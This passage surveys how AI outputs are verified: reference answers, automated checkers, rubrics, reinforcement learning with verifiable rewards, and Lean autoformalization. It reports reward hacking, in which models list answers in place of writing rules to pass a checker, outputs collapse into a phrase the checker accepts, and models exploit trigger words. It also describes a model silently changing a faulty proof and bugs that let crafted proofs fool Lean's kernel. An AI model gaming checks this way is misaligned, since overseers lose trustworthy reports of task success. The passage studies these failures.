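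## Reference answers and rubrics: checking with ground truth at hand

Laddha and colleagues gave their small judges the correct answers, which turned much of the judging into comparison. Researchers describe many other tasks as having ground truth available, but the phrase can mean three things:

- A correct answer exists. A particular beach holds some exact number of grains of sand, though nobody has counted them.
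- Somebody has the answer. CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems whose official solutions are private. When Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited it for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they had to derive their own solutions. A model that judges CritPt answers has only the problem to go on.
- The verifier sees the answer. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has a model grade answers to questions about business cases, and the grading prompt includes a sample answer from the instructor's solution.

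A verifier that sees the reference answer only has to judge whether a candidate answer is equivalent to it, not whether the candidate is true. If the verifier doesn't see the reference answer, researchers can still use it to measure how well the verifier judges, but judging is no easier.

Deciding whether an answer matches the reference also takes some judgment. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs human graders to reject "December" if the reference is "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" as long as the extra detail isn't wrong. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of a rule-based checker that rejected 45° because the reference was π/4, although the two are equivalent when the question asks for an angle.

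### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much a reference answer helps a model judge responses. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the benchmark MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each response received three human grades. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the rest.

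The human graders also marked each judge's own answers, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows the agreement between judges and human graders as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: human reference |
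|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judge models, all released in 2024, did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong themselves. They therefore had almost no verification advantage where it would have been most useful. With a human-written reference, they judged these questions about as well as those they had got right.

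A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a reference. In a second test, judges had to pick the correct response from a pair. Giving GPT-4o its own answer raised its agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly.

A model can write the reference, as long as it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall agreement was 0.69 when they were given human references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answers, a difference within the margins of error. Without a reference, it was 0.46. Experts could therefore check model-written answers instead of writing their own. When the references contained a deliberate mistake, agreement fell to 0.21, well below the 0.50 for a reference taken from an unrelated question. In a few cases, a judge identified the mistake and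 did not follow the reference.

The human graders also saw the human-written references. Some of the agreement may come from judges and graders relying on the same text, and a mistake in that text could have misled both.

### How often answer checkers err

When answers are short, an ordinary program can compare them with the reference. Huang and colleagues tested three such rule-based checkers on answers to mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o's comparisons as the standard, after confirming that they closely matched human judgments. About 99% or more of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted 78% to 95% of the correct answers, depending on the checker and the problem set. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they accepted 35% to 58% of the correct answers. The rules also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger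 solvers, so they can understate a stronger solver's lead.

Many of these rejections have little to do with mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Four checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the rewrites, and spacing and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures. Models don't produce such variants in the same proportions, so these aren't error rates for real answers. Another checker accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000 because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which may be fine for a measurement but not for a count.

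A language model can recognise equivalences that nobody wrote a rule for. Huang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained for this purpose, recheck the answers that one set of rules had rejected. On the hardest problem set, the share of correct answers accepted rose from 88% to 98%, while precision fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports that a small model trained to compare answers with references performed as well as much larger ones. Judging equivalence seems to require far less ability than solving the problem.

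*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and finds that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models tend to accept wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

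One exception to this pattern comes from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), in which human raters with the official answers to legal questions checked a model's grading. The published counts imply that the model rejected 15% of correct answers and accepted only 3% of wrong ones. The model was stricter than the raters about correct answers that left out details, which is partly a disagreement about the grading rules. If a solver were right 60% of the time, about 98% of the answers this grader accepted would be correct, compared with 79% for the language model on the mathematics problems.

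These rates are for ordinary wrong answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that worked so well with the rules also accepted 18% of gibberish answers, even though it had the reference answer. Accepting gibberish matters most when developers use a checker's verdicts as training rewards, because the solver may learn to produce whatever the checker accepts.

A reference also helps less when many different outputs are acceptable. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write scripts to check programs for scientific data analysis, then compared their verdicts on 424 solutions with the verdicts of scripts written by doctoral students. When the model could see the output of a reference solution, its scripts accepted 66% of correct solutions and rejected 91% of wrong ones. Without that output, its scripts rejected every correct solution, yet still agreed with the students' scripts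 85% of the time, because only about 14% of the solutions were correct. Even the scripts written with the reference output were a weak filter, since the published rates imply that only 39 of the 72 solutions they accepted were correct.

### Splitting a judgment with a rubric

A rubric splits one large judgment into several smaller ones. One of the finance questions in *No Free Labels* asks how a two-year lease costing $21,000 affects a company's accounts after nine months, when the company has paid $3,000. The reference answer is an expense of $7,875, of which $4,875 is still owed. A rubric could award one point for spreading the cost evenly over the two years, one for charging nine months of it, and one for subtracting the $3,000 paid. The judge can then check each step separately, and a solver that gets only the last step wrong still earns two points.

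Rubric items that state an expected result work like small reference answers. An item such as "explains the treatment clearly" still requires a judgment of quality, but a narrower one than grading the whole answer.

How a rubric combines its items affects how much the judge's errors matter. If each item is worth a point, an occasional mistake changes the score only slightly. But if an answer must satisfy every item to pass, small error rates add up, as they do when a verifier checks every step of a proof.

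In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a rubric raised the correlation between a language model's grades and an expert's from 0.20 to 0.63 on long financial tasks. Human graders with the rubric reached 0.97, so the language model was still much worse at applying it. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for grading without the rubric, so the improvement may come from the expertise in the rubric as much as from splitting the judgment into parts. The human graders disagreed with the expert more often about whether someone could verify and maintain the financial model, and rarely about numbers.

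In *BizSage* (2026), GPT-4o and five people with doctoral-level training scored 100 pieces of business research on the same rubric. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human score was above 0.75 on every dimension. The paper concludes that GPT-4o's scores are well calibrated, but a rank correlation can't show this, because adding two points to every GPT-4o score would leave the correlation unchanged.

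Even a judge that applies every item perfectly will give bad grades if the rubric is bad. The rubric's author has to anticipate what good answers might contain, and models are worse at this than at judging candidate answers. If the rubric omits a valid approach, an answer that uses it loses points. Gupta and Joshi also distinguish errors in judging from errors in the rubric. They cite a study in which models trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark, while those trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0.

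Writing good criteria also takes time. The doctoral students in *D3-Gym* spent 175 hours on checking scripts for 50 tasks, or three and a half hours per task. That effort can be worthwhile when graders reuse the same criteria for hundreds of answers. An expert might grade a single answer faster without writing criteria first.

### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers they took from MT-Bench were wrong or had invalid reasoning. Ansari and colleagues found faults on a similar scale in physics when they had faculty members and graduate researchers review six benchmarks to find out why answers had been marked wrong. For four of the benchmarks, the reviewers examined questions on which the original grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in a separate audit run.

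| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty problem or reference | Correct answer misgraded | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

One PHYBench problem describes two spacecraft that move equally fast relative to a flowing medium and asks for the lowest speed the medium could have. The reference answer simplifies to zero. But the problem allows the spacecraft to have different speeds, which would be impossible if the medium were at rest.

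The reviewers' verdicts are also uncertain. They saw an AI-written preliminary review. When two people reviewed the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third review settled those cases. The reviewers also examined only rejected answers, so they could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

This selection affects the corrected scores. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47% on all 202 questions to 79% on the 116 that remained after the researchers removed those judged faulty. If the model had failed every removed question, dropping them would have raised its score to 82% without any other correction. So the increase adds little to the reviewers' judgment as evidence that those questions were faulty.

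The CritPt audit avoids this problem because experts reviewed 56 of the 70 challenges regardless of how the model had done. They found errors in 21 of them, all in the problem statements, since the official solutions were private. One challenge was to find the energy of a quantum system, but the problem statement left out which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewers repaired 19 of the challenges and dropped two.

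GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before the repairs and 87.5% after them when judged against the reviewers' own solutions. Its published score on all 70 challenges was 32.3%. The 14 unreviewed challenges can't fully explain the difference, because the model would still have scored about 66% if it had failed all of them. Errors in the official solutions or in the original grading might explain it, but checking would require access to both.

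### How wrong references distort a measured advantage

Suppose researchers use reference answers to score a solver and a verifier, neither of which can see the references. As in the earlier worked example, the solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose also that 20% of the references are wrong, that these errors are spread evenly over the questions, and that no answer matches a wrong reference. Every answer to a question with a wrong reference is then marked wrong, so out of 100 answers, 60 are correct but only 48 are marked correct.

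| | True value | Measured with 20% wrong references |
|---|---|---|
| Solver accuracy | 60% | 48% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| True negative rate | 70% | 56% |
| Precision | 82% | 65% |
| Verifier gain | 22 points | 17 points |
| Verifier accuracy minus solver accuracy | 22 points | 24 points |

Wrong references lower both precision and solver accuracy by the same proportion, so if *w* is the share of wrong references,

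$$\text{measured gain} = (1-w) \times \text{true gain}$$

The same faulty references that make the verification advantage look smaller on one measure make it look larger on another, the raw difference in accuracy. The solver loses 12 points, while the verifier loses only about 10 because some of the correct answers it mistakenly rejected now count as correctly rejected.

In both MT-Bench and CritPt, the faults affected 37.5% of the items reviewed. If every fault caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a true gain of 22 points would appear as about 14. An ambiguous problem statement causes this marking error only when the solver interprets it differently from the author.

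The distortion can be worse when the verifier sees the references. A verifier that compares answers with the references perfectly would appear to make no mistakes, and its measured gain would be 52 points. But it would reject 12 of the 60 correct answers because their references are wrong, so its true gain would be 40 points. If the solver repeated the reference's mistake in half of its eight wrong answers to the questions with wrong references, the verifier would accept those four answers, and the measured gain would be 48 points and the true gain 32. Such shared mistakes are more likely when a model wrote the references.

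Wrong references also matter more as solvers improve. If a solver is right 95% of the time and 5% of the references are wrong, nearly half of the answers marked wrong are correct. In the 250 cases that Ansari and colleagues reviewed, a perfect verifier would have disagreed with the original grader at least 95 times, so its true negative rate, scored against the original grades, would have been at most 62%.

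## Criteria for tasks suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A wrong reference answer distorts a measurement, but in training it can also change what a model learns. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or rule scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, and credit DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

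1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely.

If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of attempt *i*, its advantage is

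$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In Rad and colleagues' idealised analysis, a problem the model never solves therefore stays unsolved, however good the checker is.

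### Wei's five criteria and Karpathy's three

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*. It states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and he listed five properties that make a task suitable:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
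- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalability:** many checks can run at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- **Graded reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested judging tasks by how far an AI can practise them. Practice requires an environment that is *resettable* (the model can start again), *efficient* (it can make many attempts) and *rewardable* (an automated process can score each attempt).

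The lists overlap less than they seem to. Wei's speed criterion covers only the check, while Karpathy's efficiency criterion covers the whole attempt. An experiment that takes a week and ends in a one-second measurement meets Wei's criterion but not Karpathy's. Wei doesn't mention resetting, which is trivial for a mathematics problem but not for an agent that sends emails from a real account. Karpathy asks for an automated score but doesn't require it to be accurate or to reflect degrees of success.

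Some of these properties belong to the task. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes seconds to propose and years to test, and faster computers wouldn't change that. Others depend on tooling. For *UI-Mate* (2026), a model that operates a computer through its screen, Tencent built a system of cloud virtual machines that could run many isolated copies of a task at once. This made desktop work resettable and scalable without changing the work itself.

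Noise and graded rewards depend on both the task and the checker. Wei points out that writing an answer key or a set of tests in advance can make checking easier. Designers can also build a task around an answer they have chosen. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks that depended on private conventions, such as dividing by 235 instead of 240, and put those conventions in a separate document. Because they had chosen the conventions, a program could check every answer. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of its attempts with the document and none without it. The researchers did not train a model on these tasks, so it is unknown whether such tasks teach a model anything useful.

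### What the criteria predict

As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular. If so, nearly all the solved benchmarks were easy to verify from the start, and they can't show that models are harder to train on other tasks. The prediction about solvable tasks is also hard to refute, since anyone can call an unsolved task unsolvable. His main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions and tests them. The law is about training, but AlphaEvolve shows that a good checker helps a search.

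One criterion is that the task has an objectively correct answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate on tasks where people disagree about the right answer. If 70% of people prefer one summary and 30% prefer another, any fixed verdict contradicts at least 30% of them. The theorem doesn't show that training against such a checker would fail.

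Checks should be fast and scalable, mainly because training requires so many of them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models for 1,000 steps with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, which amounts to about a million checks. With 100 checks running at once, the full set would take under three hours if each check lasted a second, and 71 days if each lasted ten minutes.

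Noise has received the most study. Rad and colleagues assume that a checker makes its errors at random, with the same rates for every attempt. Correct attempts then have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by

$$\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The model improves if the checker accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, which is also the condition for a positive verifier gain. It gets worse if the difference is negative. Experiments with a small model writing Python programs showed the same change of direction at zero.

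The analysis also predicts that random errors only slow learning down. In practice, training stops at some point, so a slower run ends with a lower score. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the Python experiments, the score was 20.8 with a clean checker. When TPR − FPR was 0.3, the score was 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances.

Checker errors are far more harmful when a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker for arithmetic problems also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a checker without this flaw. With a similar flaw for answers opening with "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

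An audit before training can miss such a flaw. If 1% of a model's wrong answers contain the trigger and the checker is otherwise perfect, TPR − FPR is 0.99. Once every answer contains the trigger, the checker accepts everything and the difference is zero. Wei's low-noise criterion therefore has to hold for the answers the model will produce during training, which nobody has seen when training begins.

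Scores can also improve without a working checker. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on a set of MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The training method may have strengthened habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. Either way, a rising score is weak evidence for the verifier's law unless researchers also run the training with random rewards for comparison.

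### When every criterion must pass

A pass-or-fail reward becomes rare when an answer has to meet many requirements. If an answer must meet ten criteria and has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). Tian and colleagues write such a reward as a product of ones and zeros and call it "exponentially sparse".

GRPO can still work with a 35% success rate because it needs groups that contain both passing and failing attempts. The table shows how often groups of eight attempts contain both.

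| Each criterion passes | All ten pass | Groups with both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 90% | 35% | 97% |
| 75% | 6% | 37% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A model that meets 60% of the criteria on average is partway to a good answer, but it gets no training signal from 95% of its groups.

Measured rewards can be just as sparse. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward under a pass-or-fail rubric, and that one answer received zero despite scoring 0.92 on the rubric. Graded versions of the reward gave some credit to 62% of answers. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), models were trained to rewrite search queries, and scores differed within only 6.5% of groups under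 a hit-or-miss reward, compared with 41.4% under a graded one.

Reward sparsity matters most when the model rarely succeeds at the start of training. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a pass-or-fail reward on two kinds of puzzle. Over 1,000 training steps, the success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%, but on FlowFree, where the solver connects matching dots without crossing lines, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

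Partial credit adds little once a model succeeds fairly often. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward with one based on the share of tests a program passed. Partial credit was faster early on, but in the main comparison the two trained models either both solved or both failed 97% of the 3,521 training problems. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) found average scores of 48.2 with partial credit and 48.0 without it on question-answering benchmarks. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends pass-or-fail rewards after dropping problems on which a model's attempts all pass or all fail. Its partial-credit reward changed the ranking of 14.3% of pairs of attempts, but 87% of those changes were among wrong answers.

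These results are consistent with each other if graded rewards mainly help a model reach its first successes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses them for this purpose, giving credit for each test passed for 100 steps and then rewarding the model only for passing all the tests. Training was faster and steadier than with the strict reward from the start.

Wei suggests that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples also gives a graded reward. This works when the solution is a program that can run on many inputs. When each example is a separate problem, the average measures the model rather than any one solution, and failed attempts at the same problem all score zero.

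Partial credit can also reward a coding agent for adding most of a requested feature while breaking something that used to work. The reward in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives partial credit for new behaviour only if every test of existing behaviour still passes. An attempt that meets all 12 new requirements but fails one of 100 old tests scores zero.

### A starting state and a finished state

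For computer-use tasks, the checker inspects the state of the machine after the agent has finished. *UI-Mate*'s developers generate tasks and checkers automatically, and they require every checker *R* to satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

Here ℰ<sub>0</sub> is the task's starting state, and ℰ* is a reference state in which the task is complete. The first condition rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, and the second rules out checkers that reject the reference solution.

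But this tests the checker on only one wrong state and one supposedly correct one. Suppose the task is to export the March sales figures as a PDF. A checker that looks only for a PDF in the right folder meets both conditions, but it would also accept a blank page. A checker that requires a file name the user never asked for also meets them if the reference file happens to have that name. So does a checker that looks for February's figures, if the reference export mistakenly contains them too. *UI-Mate* calls this last problem a shared blind spot.

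They therefore add two more tests. The checker must reject a finished state that has been altered to look plausible but be wrong, and it must accept a state that reaches the goal in a different legitimate way. They also repair checkers when agents' real attempts expose a shortcut, since a few prepared states can't cover everything an agent might do.

Some checkers for computer-use tasks are language models that judge a record of the agent's actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that one earlier judge accepted at least 45% of failed attempts and another at least 22%, while the paper's own judge accepted close to zero. Giving the earlier judges the same underlying model as the new one helped only modestly, so most of the improvement came from the design.

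### Wrong answers that pass the checker

The main danger in RLVR is that the model learns to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) measured it in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* using a puzzle about trains. The model is given descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that distinguishes them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker runs the rule on the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with their true directions.

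A model can pass by listing each train's direction (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound) instead of finding a rule. Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming the trains before running the answer, because a list of names then fails while a real rule still works.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model were trained for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. The two checkers' scores for the first copy rose together until about step 250. After that the original checker's score kept rising while the renaming checker's score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the second copy.

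The original checker was fast and deterministic, and it judged real rules correctly. Its only flaw was that it didn't enforce the instruction to write a rule.

Some released models took the same shortcut. GPT-5 nano took it on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, and GPT-5 on one. GPT-5 mini never took it at low reasoning effort, but at high effort it did so on more than 80 of 1,000 puzzles. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the models they believed had no RLVR training. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so the comparison between the two Olmo copies is better evidence about the cause.

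Language models used as checkers can fail more crudely. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the checker accepted as correct answers.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR creates such behaviour or only preserves what the original model already did. One theoretical argument for preservation is that, if training keeps the model close to its original version, the best it can do is multiply the probability of every accepted answer to a problem by the same factor. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then stays the same. If the earlier worked example describes a single problem and the checker always accepts the same wrong answers, training can raise accuracy from 60% to at most 82%, the checker's precision. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, the checker makes errors independently on each attempt. Correct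 answers then receive a higher average reward than any wrong answer, and eventually dominate the model's output.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show why training can depart from what the argument for preservation predicts. They trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer to each. Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

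A checker's errors do more harm when they reward the same wrong answer on many problems, because a model uses the same weights for every problem. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one of 64 problems, training on the other 63 makes that answer less likely on all of them. If it accepts the answer on all 64, training on each problem makes the answer more likely on the others. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered. Two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart, so the best errors to fix first are those that a model can exploit with the same answer on many problems.

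*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also found that false acceptances were the harmful errors. It compared an exact checker with seven deliberately flawed ones on tasks where models explain the decisions of programmed policies. A checker that was too lenient reduced the true reward in every repeated run.

### Training without an exact checker

Many tasks have no answer key or test. One substitute researchers have tried is to reward attempts that match the model's own most common answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the most common answers were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because when the most common answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and still scored zero. On one small set of competition problems, this method raised a model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%.

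The method breaks down in longer training on larger problem sets. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising, because the model was becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate. Providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented this collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

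Rubrics scored by a language model extend RLVR to medicine and writing, but the judge's errors can increase during training. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, it showed no such trend. Even after training with the strong judge, judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric was incomplete. Other methods use no checker and instead reward the model for assigning a high probability to a reference answer after its reasoning.

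Training can therefore work on some tasks that lack an exact checker, so Wei's criteria are not strict requirements. His prediction that AI will solve whatever is easy to verify needs a stronger condition, because a checker can be fast, use few resources and usually be right, yet still reward a shortcut. Training then raises the model's score but may leave the task unsolved.

### Easy to train does not mean easy for the model to check

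A task can suit RLVR well even if the model is no better at checking answers than at solving problems. The checker is usually a program with a reference answer or a set of tests, neither of which the model sees. For example, Wei lists adding two 900-digit numbers as a task where checking takes about as much work as solving. With an answer key, a program can score a million attempts at such sums almost instantly, which makes the task trainable even though checking is still no easier for the model than solving.

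Training a model to solve problems does not reliably make it a better judge. For each of three Qwen2.5 models, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one copy to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. They then had all the models judge solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
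|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to solve tasks barely changed the raw accuracy of the smallest model's verdicts, lowered the middle one's and raised the largest one's. Always giving the more common verdict would score at least 50%, so the smallest model was still useless as a judge after training.

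Training to judge, however, did improve solving. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the models trained only to judge solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, from smallest to largest. The models trained to solve got 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%, and the largest of them used almost four times as many tokens as the largest model trained to judge.

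## Turning tasks into machine-checkable form: formal statements and generated tests

Most tasks don't come with a checker that RLVR could use, but developers can sometimes build one. They can translate a mathematical claim into a formal language so that a program can check any proof of it, or they can have a model write tests for software. Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement or the tests match what people wanted.

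### From an ordinary claim to a checked proof

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language that a proof checker can read. Much recent work uses Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. The whole process has four steps:

1. A person states a claim in ordinary language.
2. A model translates the claim into a formal statement.
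3. A model searches for a formal proof, often failing many times.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed logical rules, checks every step of the proof.

An unreliable model can safely do the third step because the fourth checks its work. A formal proof is a certificate, and the kernel can reject a bad one without mathematical judgment. The second step has no comparable check. Lean confirms that the formal statement *compiles*, meaning that its terms are defined and fit together, but it can't compare the statement with what the person meant.

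If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and whatever axioms the proof uses, so readers have to check which axioms those are. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. For one text-handling function, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string while the compiled code returned the whole text, and anything could be proved from that contradiction. Lean's list of the axioms used in the proof included an extra one, which assumes the compiler's results are correct.

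The kernel can also have bugs. One bug, fixed in July 2026, let a malicious program prove any theorem (Lean, 2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, but according to the release notes, an attacker could have exploited a different bug in nanoda at the same time. A second checker therefore protects well against accidents but less well against a model that has learned to attack checkers.

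The kernel also does not check the original, informal proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

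Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The difference matters to someone who wants to reuse the paper's estimate, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

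### Translations that change the claim

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is an attempt to state it in Lean for even numbers from 6 up:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

The last condition holds whenever *p* + *q* is at most *n*, although it looks like another way to write *p* + *q* = *n*. Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers (ℕ) stops at zero because they have no negatives. Setting *p* and *q* to 3 therefore satisfies the condition for every *n* in the theorem. For *n* = 20, for example, 6 − 20 is 0.

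The kernel correctly accepts a proof of this statement because the statement is true. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) submitted a version with this flaw to an online checking tool, and it passed all six kernel checks. In a separate audit, the pair (3, 3) satisfied the formal condition for all 999,998 even numbers, but its sum was correct for only one of them.

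Contradictory hypotheses have a similar effect. If a theorem applies only to numbers that are both greater than 1 and less than 0, it applies to no number, so any conclusion follows.

Other mistranslations make a statement false instead of trivial. Kevin Buzzard, who leads an Imperial College London project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. A version that allows all natural numbers, including 0, still compiles, but it can't be proved because *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

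Proof search therefore helps to expose translations that claim too much, but it doesn't catch those that claim too little. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows both errors for the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One faulty version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, so it fails for the empty set. The other is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem. A failed search doesn't always mean the translation is wrong, because a correctly translated theorem may just be hard to prove.

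### How often translations are faithful

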